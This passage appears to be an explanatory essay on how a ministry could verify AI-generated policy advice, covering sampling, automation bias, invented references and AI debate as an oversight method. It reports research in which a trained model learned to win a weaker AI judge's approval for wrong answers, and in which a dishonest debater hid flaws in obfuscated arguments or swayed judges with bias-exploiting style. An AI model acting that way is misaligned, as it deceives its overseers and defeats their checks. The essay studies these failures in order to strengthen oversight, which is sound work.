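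In *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, You, Cao and Gurevych (2026) are more concerned with what happens to the claims that nobody checks. Reviewers judge these by cheap signals such as polished writing or technical density. Let q be the share of submissions that reviewers check properly, and let r be the variance of the errors in their quick judgements divided by the variance in the true quality of the work. You and colleagues calculate the correlation between scores and true quality as

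ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r).

The paper's stated assumption implies that reviewers check some submissions fully and only guess at the rest. In that case, (1 − q) should not be squared in the formula. If reviewers check three quarters of the submissions and r is 1, the correlation is then 0.89, rather than the 0.97 that the formula gives by treating every score as a blend of checking and guessing. It falls to 0.78 when they check only 37.5 per cent, as in the ministry with twice as many reports.

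You and colleagues also show that when few claims get a proper check, authors can gain more from an hour of polishing than from an hour of getting the answer right, and past a certain point a self-interested author stops trying to be right at all. They conclude that AI tools should do actual checks, such as running code, instead of imitating reviewers' scores. Their model includes no penalty for authors whose errors are discovered, but a government contract could include one. If cutting a corner saves the consultancy $10,000 and reviewers have a one-in-ten chance of discovering it, a penalty above $100,000 would remove the financial incentive. This would deter carelessness, but not errors that the consultancy doesn't know about.

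### Whether reviewers' capacity can grow

None of these arguments requires human capacity to be fixed. Naito allows it to grow steadily, and You and colleagues predict a collapse only if it stays constant while claims multiply. Both assume that capacity grows more slowly than the volume of work, so it matters how much training and better tools can increase it.

Training reviewers seems to achieve little. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training did not improve the quality of their reports, although the estimate was imprecise. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

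Software could do more. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and AI systems found between 30 and 71 of them, mostly for less than a dollar per paper. But the best system also made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many were correct. If a person needs five minutes to judge each comment, one paper takes more than four hours, while reviewers in one of the training trials took less than two hours to review a whole manuscript. A tool like this increases capacity only if most of its comments are right or people can quickly dismiss the wrong ones.

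The ministry can also shorten each check by requiring in its contract that every number link to the page, dataset or line of code it came from. A 20-minute check might then take ten minutes, which would offset a doubling in the number of reports, as the last row of the table shows. The consultancy can easily add these links as it works, but if they are missing, a reviewer has to reconstruct them afterwards.

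### What a random sample can find

Organisations that cannot check everything usually check a random sample. If a kind of error occurs in a fraction p of all items, the chance that n random checks include at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance, reviewers need

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p. An error that affects one item in 20 takes 59 checks, or about 20 hours at 20 minutes each. An error that affects one item in 1,000 takes 2,995 checks, or about 1,000 hours.

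These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they look at. If they recognise only 30 per cent, the rarer error takes almost 10,000 checks to find. Estimating how common an error is takes a larger sample than finding one case.

Sampling works best on large numbers of similar items. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recommends it for claims that AI reviewers have already accepted. Experts would check a random sample, publish the error rate and repeat this whenever the models change. Sampling works less well on a single recommendation. If one wrong number out of 900 would reverse the ministry's decision, checking 300 at random gives a one-in-three chance of finding it. The reviewers would do better to use sensitivity analysis to identify the influential inputs, check all of those, and sample from the rest.

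### AI summaries in UK asylum cases

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide claims. These summaries are part of individual case files, not policy advice, but the department also has far more AI output than its experts can check. Most of what the public knows comes from Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, obtained its information through parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests.

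Between April and July 2026, Home Office experts checked 203 summaries, or about 0.3 per cent of an estimated 70,000. The estimate is based on the average number of cases per month, because the department has not disclosed the real figure. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22 per cent of the 203 failed the first assessment. The experts examined 56 summaries at a second stage, and 30 failed. That is 15 per cent of the original sample, compared with 9 per cent in the department's published pilot.

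If the experts chose the 203 summaries at random, they could measure a failure rate of 22 per cent to within about six percentage points, whether the total was 7,000 or 70,000. The small percentage checked is therefore not in itself a reason to doubt the rate. However, checking a sample does not correct the errors outside it. If between 15 and 22 per cent of all the summaries were unfit for use, caseworkers received roughly 10,000 to 16,000 bad ones, and experts had seen almost none of them.

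The two assessments may have used different standards, so the summaries have not necessarily got worse since the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that a summary now fails if the experts find it unhelpful for getting an overview of the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The experts also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score on this does not make it fail. A summary that accurately reports everything except the applicant's imprisonment could therefore pass.

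In its response to WIRED, the Home Office said that trained caseworkers make every decision and use AI only to help them navigate interview records and policy information (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). The department added that it regularly monitors the tools and has promised to publish updated evaluations.

That makes the caseworker's own reading the main safeguard. In the pilot, caseworkers with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster than the comparison group, taking about 49 minutes rather than about 72. Illingworth argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. That may be too strong, because a good overview can help someone read a long document faster but just as carefully. We can't tell from the time saving alone which of these happened.

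Checking was also slower than necessary because the pilot tool's summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left this out to keep the tool technically simple. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The experts' much smaller sample contained 45 summaries that failed the first assessment, so the department would learn very little from voluntary reports alone.

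### Planted errors in peer review

More time does not guarantee that reviewers will find the errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) measured how many they find, using data from a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, the researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into papers and sent out three of these altered papers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each one. On average they found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about a third at best.

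Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so this figure is only a rough guide to ordinary review. Evidence from real errors is no more encouraging. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. The replication teams that worked with the original code for a day also missed most of the known errors.

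*(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on epidemiology, points out that journal reviewers seldom receive the data or code, so they cannot check the most important parts of an analysis, and that they would not realistically have time to do so anyway. The water ministry could give its own reviewers the data and code, but reviewers may also lack some of the necessary expertise. *The present and future of peer review* notes that it is hard to find reviewers who can assess every aspect of a paper. A water recommendation combines hydrology, statistics, economics and law, and the ministry has hired two hydrologists and a statistician. If the main error is in the forecast of crop prices, all three may miss it.

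### Accepting a machine's answer too readily

Reviewers can also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Naito recalls psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that automation leaves people with the work that suits them least, which is watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. People check less when errors are rare, so a more accurate model's remaining errors can be harder to catch.

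*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an experiment with 758 consultants, some of whom used a language model. Those who used it did much better than the others on tasks the model could handle, but worse on a similarly difficult task that it could not. Although the consultants were professionals doing realistic work, they could not easily tell from a task whether the model could handle it. A ministry's reviewers will often have the same difficulty.

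Fluent writing makes this worse because people tend to judge a statement as true if it is easy to read. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Celik and Al-Hashimi cite, those with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports and does not show that confidence caused the lower effort.

People sometimes trust machines too little. Naito also cites experiments in which readers rated the same text as less accurate when it was labelled "AI-generated", regardless of whether it was true or who had written it. A label can therefore make reviewers reject good advice without helping them recognise bad advice. It would be better for reviewers to write down their own rough estimate of the shortage before they see the consultancy's, so that they notice if the model's figure is three times as high.

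### False references and other cheap checks

Some errors that anyone could find in minutes still get through review. In 2025, journalists discovered that a health workforce plan Deloitte had written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador cited research papers that do not exist. The same year, Deloitte refunded the Australian government part of its fee for a report with false references. In July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, a UK judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused an asylum claim by a Moroccan woman and her child.

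Expert reviewers miss such references too. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers that passed peer review in 2025 at two leading computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI system had probably invented.

Looking up 100 references at two minutes each takes just over three hours. In these cases, either nobody looked them up, or somebody did and the result changed nothing. The reviewers may have assumed that a professional firm's references were real, which was usually a safe assumption before language models.

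These cases tell us much less about errors that are harder to find. Checking whether the references are real doesn't establish whether the recommendation is right. The public also hears mostly about errors that outsiders can find. A journalist can search for a paper's title, but can't discover a wrong coefficient in a model that the government hasn't released. The number of false references found therefore can't be used to estimate how many wrong coefficients remain hidden.

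### Formal quality assurance

Governments try to prevent such failures with written standards. The UK government published the Aqua Book, its guidance on producing sound analysis, in 2015 after serious modelling mistakes in a rail franchise competition. The guidance separates the job of commissioning an analysis from the jobs of doing it and assuring its quality. It also distinguishes verification, which means checking whether the analysts built the model correctly, from validation, which means checking whether the model suits the question. Under the guidance, the amount of assurance should be proportionate to the risk.

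Under such a standard, the water ministry would need records of the assumptions, tests and remaining uncertainty, and someone independent of the consultancy to take responsibility for assurance. The main burden would be that person's time, which depends on how the ministry interprets "proportionate". It is hard to show whether the standard works because departments do not run the same project both with and without it. A ministry could get some evidence by planting errors in a few models before assurance and counting how many the process misses.

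The CRAFT principles, by Fourie and colleagues, apply to language models in policymaking. The name stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency.

| Principle | What it demands | Where the cost arises |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Staff choose the model and data deliberately, and can still do the work without the model | Keeping up skills that the model would otherwise replace |
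| Rigour | Staff verify the model's information against original sources | Every claim that needs a check |
| Accountability | A named person answers for each decision | Enough time for that person to understand the work |
| Fairness | Staff look for groups and views that the model has left out | Finding and consulting other sources |
| Transparency | Staff disclose how they used the model, in more detail when it contributed to the substance | Keeping records |

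Fourie and colleagues do not estimate these costs or test whether the principles improve policy. They used a language model to help write their paper, and state that they verified every factual claim. Checking every claim is realistic for a short brief. But the ministry has 400 hours of checking to do and only 300 hours of staff time, and the rigour principle does not help it decide which quarter of the claims to leave unchecked.

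Accountability is also weaker than it looks if the accountable person has no time to review the work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* warns that "from the outside a signature looks the same as a review". An official who has to sign off 40 recommendations a month may approve work that nobody has read. Blaming the official afterwards does not protect the farmers. The ministry could ask the official to record which claims somebody checked, how, and for how long, so that others can tell whether the work was reviewed before it was signed.

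### Matching the depth of review to the stakes

If reviewers cannot check everything, they should spend their time where it prevents the most harm. A rough guide is

benefit per hour = (chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss if nobody finds it) / hours needed.

The water ministry's reviewers might make the following estimates. The figures are invented, and real ones would be just as rough.

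| Check | Chance of an error | Chance of finding it | Loss if missed | Hours | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the irrigation efficiency | 10% | 80% | $5 million | 4 | $100,000 |
| Choice of evapotranspiration equation | 20% | 50% | $10 million | 40 | $25,000 |
| Whether 100 references exist | 5% | 95% | $400,000 | 3 | $6,300 |
| Source of a minor crop figure | 10% | 80% | $10,000 | 4 | $200 |

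The irrigation efficiency and the minor crop figure are equally likely to be wrong and take equally long to check, but checking the irrigation efficiency is worth 500 times as much. Checking every input equally would waste most of the reviewers' time. The reference check is worth more than its direct benefit, because one invented source is a good reason to check the rest of the consultancy's work more closely.

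The same reasoning applies to whole recommendations. A leaflet about garden watering may need an hour from one official, while a cut in allowances that could bankrupt farms deserves weeks of work, access to the code and perhaps a second model. Reviewers should also look harder at decisions that are difficult to reverse. The ministry can correct a temporary cut next season, but it cannot easily bring back a farm that has closed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes some software teams that already work in a similar way. A person reviews only the changes the team considers risky, and tests and AI reviewers handle the rest.

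Naito objects that if the volume of work grows faster than the error rate falls, the number of serious failures rises even though each item has become safer. A thousand lightly reviewed, low-stakes recommendations could together do more damage than one bad water policy. The ministry should set the depth of review for each category of advice by its total expected loss, which depends on how many recommendations it contains.

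Reviewers also have to estimate the stakes before the review, often from the consultancy's own account of which inputs matter. A consultancy that wants to avoid scrutiny can describe a debatable assumption as a minor technical detail. Reviewers can guard against this by setting aside a tenth of their 315 hours to check claims picked at random from the whole report, including the parts considered unimportant. At 20 minutes each, that allows 94 checks, enough for a 95 per cent chance of encountering any given kind of error that affects at least 3.2 per cent of the claims.

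## Using AI systems to review AI advice

AI can produce advice quickly, but the water ministry's reviewers still need about 20 minutes to check a claim. One response is to have AI systems do part of the checking, so that people have a smaller question to answer. A hydrologist who can't audit several hundred inputs in three weeks can still decide whether one canal's leakage figure matches the survey it came from.

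*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) explains when using AI systems to review AI advice could work. People can judge some things they cannot do themselves, such as a backflip. In harder cases, the flaws are too subtle for people to find, but they may recognise a flaw once somebody points it out. If the criticism is itself mistaken, somebody has to point that out too.

### An AI critic

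The simplest design adds one AI system that looks for faults.

1. The reviewers give the critic the consultancy's report, along with the code and data if they have them.
2. The critic lists possible flaws, where each one is and how to check it.
3. A program runs the checks that a computer can do, such as recalculating a total.
4. A person decides whether the other flaws are real and whether they affect the recommendation.

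*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version with a weaker AI model as the judge. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also decided without a critic, seeing only the stronger model's defence of its own answer. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Adding a round of rebuttals produced no measurable further gain.

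In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the ministry could test both conditions on a few old reports before relying on a critic.

Critics also report problems that do not exist. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but some of the reported flaws were not real. The number of problems a critic reports can depend heavily on its instructions. According to *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older open model with a standard prompt caught only 5.4 per cent of the research proposals that experts considered unsound, and approved all the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6 per cent but rejected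 about a quarter of the sound ones. If one in ten of the consultancy's claims were unsound, a critic with those rates would flag about 29 claims in every hundred, and only five or six of those would be unsound. Newer models may do better, but the reviewers will still have to balance missed flaws against false alarms.

### Two AI systems and a human judge

In debate, the design that Irving and colleagues proposed, the other side can answer the critic.

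1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. One side's gain is the other's loss, so training rewards each system for exposing the other's errors.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two AI systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The traveller now has to check only the express service. The full case for either place would also cover beaches, weather and every other destination, but the debate follows only one line of argument. If both sides choose their best argument at every turn, the outcome is evidence about the whole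 case. Similarly, someone who barely knows the rules of Go can watch two professionals play and learn from the final score which is probably stronger.

Two AI systems can narrow a dispute about a long calculation in a similar way. Suppose one system gives the total water shortage for 1,024 districts, and a second objects that the total is too high. The first must then give a separate figure for each half of the districts, and the reviewer checks that the two figures add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the figures is wrong too, and the second system picks one to dispute. They split that half again, and after ten splits they disagree about a single district. The reviewer has checked ten additions and needs to examine only that district. For a simulation of many years, the systems can halve the period instead, provided the simulation contains no chance events.

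Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a more general method called cross-examination. One side writes out every step of a calculation, and the other points to one step that does not follow from the steps before it. For a calculation of s logical steps, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits, or yes-or-no values, which is about 23 for a million steps. The theorem counts what the judge reads, not how long it takes to understand. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest opponent can always find the faulty step.

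### A flaw that neither side can find

Real debaters may not be able to find the error in a dishonest argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument so long that neither side could locate the error, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

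One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number has smaller factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding the factors, which nobody is known to have done.

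Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice, but they built similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a plausible subclaim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. After enough rounds, some of the subclaims are almost certainly false, but even that debater does not know which.

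A policy recommendation can have the same problem even if everyone is honest. If one of the 1,000 steps behind a projected shortage is wrong, an opponent who checks a small random sample will probably miss it. The judge then hears one side say there is probably a serious error and the other say there probably isn't, while every step they look at is fine. A debate about a correct recommendation could sound the same. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

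### Breaking advice into claims

Theorists have tried to repair debate in two ways. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own calculation is short.

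Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead change what the opponent has to do.

1. The prover, which defends the recommendation, splits it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two sides split that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

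The estimator no longer has to find a hidden flaw. If it suspects one, it can lower the probabilities of many subclaims, and the prover loses unless it can show that a particular probability is too low. The proof shows that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with about as much computation as the prover uses. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.

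This protection also makes some correct arguments lose. The prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the conclusion much. If a recommendation needs 100 independent claims to be true and each is 99 per cent certain, the chance that all of them are true is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The ministry should probably accept this drawback, because cutting farmers' water on the strength of such an argument would be a large risk even if all 100 claims happened to be true.

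Reviewers can also break advice into claims without holding a debate. One AI system lists the claims in the report and attaches the page, dataset or line of code that supports each one. A second system compares each claim with its evidence. People then check the claims that failed or have no evidence. For a report with four recommendations and 30 claims behind each, people would need 40 hours to check all 120 claims at 20 minutes per claim. If the AI systems could settle 80 of them, people would need about 13 hours for the rest.

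A set of true claims can still give a false impression. Barnes and Christiano saw this in their experiments, so they let debaters dispute whether the claims supported the answer. The ministry should likewise treat "these findings justify a cut of a fifth" as a separate claim and have a person judge it. The list will also omit anything the consultancy left out of its report.

### Experiments with human judges

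People have mostly judged better after hearing two opposing AI systems than after hearing one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. People were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without help, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. The debaters could show the judges parts of the stories, so reviewers who already have all the documents might gain less from a debate.

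Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran an experiment closer to a policy dispute. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debates between two AI systems raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. A single adviser can also mislead people who start out right, and a ministry that hears only from its consultancy takes a similar risk. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3 per cent of judges were still right at the end.

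*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human participants. Each judge chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser left it about the same, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after. This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because the debate group happened to start well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The two groups finished about nine points apart, and with only 80 to 90 people in each, that gap could be chance.

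Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best result in the experiment. Discussion among the judges after the debate added almost nothing. The ministry's three reviewers should therefore record their verdicts separately before discussing them.

Style can also affect a verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit common biases, sometimes for a side that accused the culprit and sometimes for a side that accused an innocent suspect. The rewrites moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary change of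 style would probably do less. But a system trained to win debates could learn which styles sway judges.

### Weaker AI judges

If people are too slow, the ministry could let a cheaper AI model judge the debate, though the evidence for this is mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though that could be chance. Panels of seven AI judges did not do significantly better than panels of three. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, those in the minority often gave in to the majority, and more often when the minority was right. In panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent.

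An AI judge can also become less reliable as other systems learn to exploit its weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and used a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The trained model learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. Also training it to act as a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. But in early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every time, so the researchers imposed limits of up to 150 words. The ministry should also limit the length of objections, and should not treat a long list of them as evidence of a bad report.

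### AI reviewers at scientific conferences

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a much larger pilot of AI reviewers at AAAI-26, an academic conference on AI. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The system also caught more planted errors than an ordinary language model did. The planted-error test is better evidence than the ratings, because authors and reviewers can like a review that misses a serious mistake.

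At another AI conference, ICLR 2025, researchers ran a randomised trial that gave reviewers AI feedback on their reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports that the system commented on more than 20,000 reviews and reviewers could revise their text or ignore the advice. The aim was to reduce uninformative reviews, so we cannot learn from the trial whether AI can find errors in the papers.

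Some evidence suggests that AI assistance changes reviewers' verdicts. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025) found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 raised papers' scores and their chances of acceptance. *Research Analysis*, an informal analysis of a conference with both AI and human reviewers, found that the AI reviewers scored papers about one point higher on average. The AI reviewers gave one paper an average of 6, while a human reviewer noticed that its benchmark was flawed and gave it 2. One case proves little, but a ministry that uses AI reviewers should check whether they approve too much.

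James Zou, who worked on the ICLR 2025 trial, said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* that AI is strongest at finding objective, checkable inconsistencies and weaker at judging novelty and significance. *Fighting Fire with Fire* adds that reviewers who privately consult similar models will make correlated errors, so three reports may provide little more independent judgment than one.

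### Tasks with and without a mechanical test

The ministry can divide the consultancy's advice along the lines that Zou suggests.

| Part of the advice | Mechanical test | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| References | Find the source and compare the passage | Whether the source is reliable |
| Arithmetic | Recalculate it | Whether it is the right calculation |
| Code | Run it on cases with known answers | Whether those cases cover a drought |
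| Evapotranspiration equation | None, though a program can try every candidate | Which equations suit this river |
| One-in-ten threshold | None | How much risk to the river is acceptable |

AI systems can do most of the work in the first three rows. AI agents already rerun well-prepared code reliably, and a person can confirm a reported mismatch in minutes. This is the kind of work that You and colleagues want from "verification-first" review. In the last two rows, an AI reviewer can offer an opinion, but nobody has a known correct answer to check it against.

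In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to make an answer key for one such task, which was to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their estimated agreement before the discussion was 53 per cent, hardly better than chance. After the discussion, it was 68 per cent among judgements they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimated that a human expert would match the labels on these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

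The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 per cent. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this result may be no better than chance. The model scored higher, 69 per cent, on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions. The human figure is also approximate, and a reader who commented on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. More time might help both the people and the models. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, but general ability does not guarantee good judgement here. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents and still scored near chance.

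Policy advice may be at least as hard to judge. The benchmark contains only cases on which experts largely agreed, and a ministry often wants help with cases on which they don't. Hydrologists might agree more about rivers than safety researchers do about research, and the ministry could find out by asking several of them to rank old proposals independently. If they agree only 53 per cent of the time, the ministry cannot tell whether an AI reviewer's ranking is right and should give it little weight. The AI system could still help by listing options and objections that the experts had missed.

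### Who checks the checker?

If an AI system checks the consultancy's model, the ministry can test that system by planting errors and seeing whether it finds them. The ministry can do this without understanding how the system works, which avoids an endless chain of checkers, each needed to inspect how the previous one works.

Shah points out in *AI meets Peer Review* that researchers often test AI reviewers by how well they predict past human scores, although those scores are subjective and biased. Planted errors avoid this problem because whoever plants them knows the right answers. Suppose the ministry's reviewers plant 60 errors in copies of old models and leave other copies unchanged. If the AI system finds 48, its detection rate for such errors is probably between 68 and 88 per cent, and the unchanged copies show how often it raises false alarms. The reviewers could also hide a single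 error in a very long calculation to see whether the system finds it.

The result holds only for errors like the planted ones. The reviewers should repeat the test whenever the AI model changes. They should also keep the consultancy from using the checker. Otherwise, the consultancy could submit draft after draft and might end up with a report that passes the check but is still wrong. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows what can happen when one system can practise against another that never changes.

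Planted errors cannot test a checker's judgement of the one-in-ten threshold, because no value is known to be correct. An AI system can calculate how many farms would lose water at a threshold of one year in ten and at one in twenty, and people can check those numbers, but the minister still has to choose the threshold.
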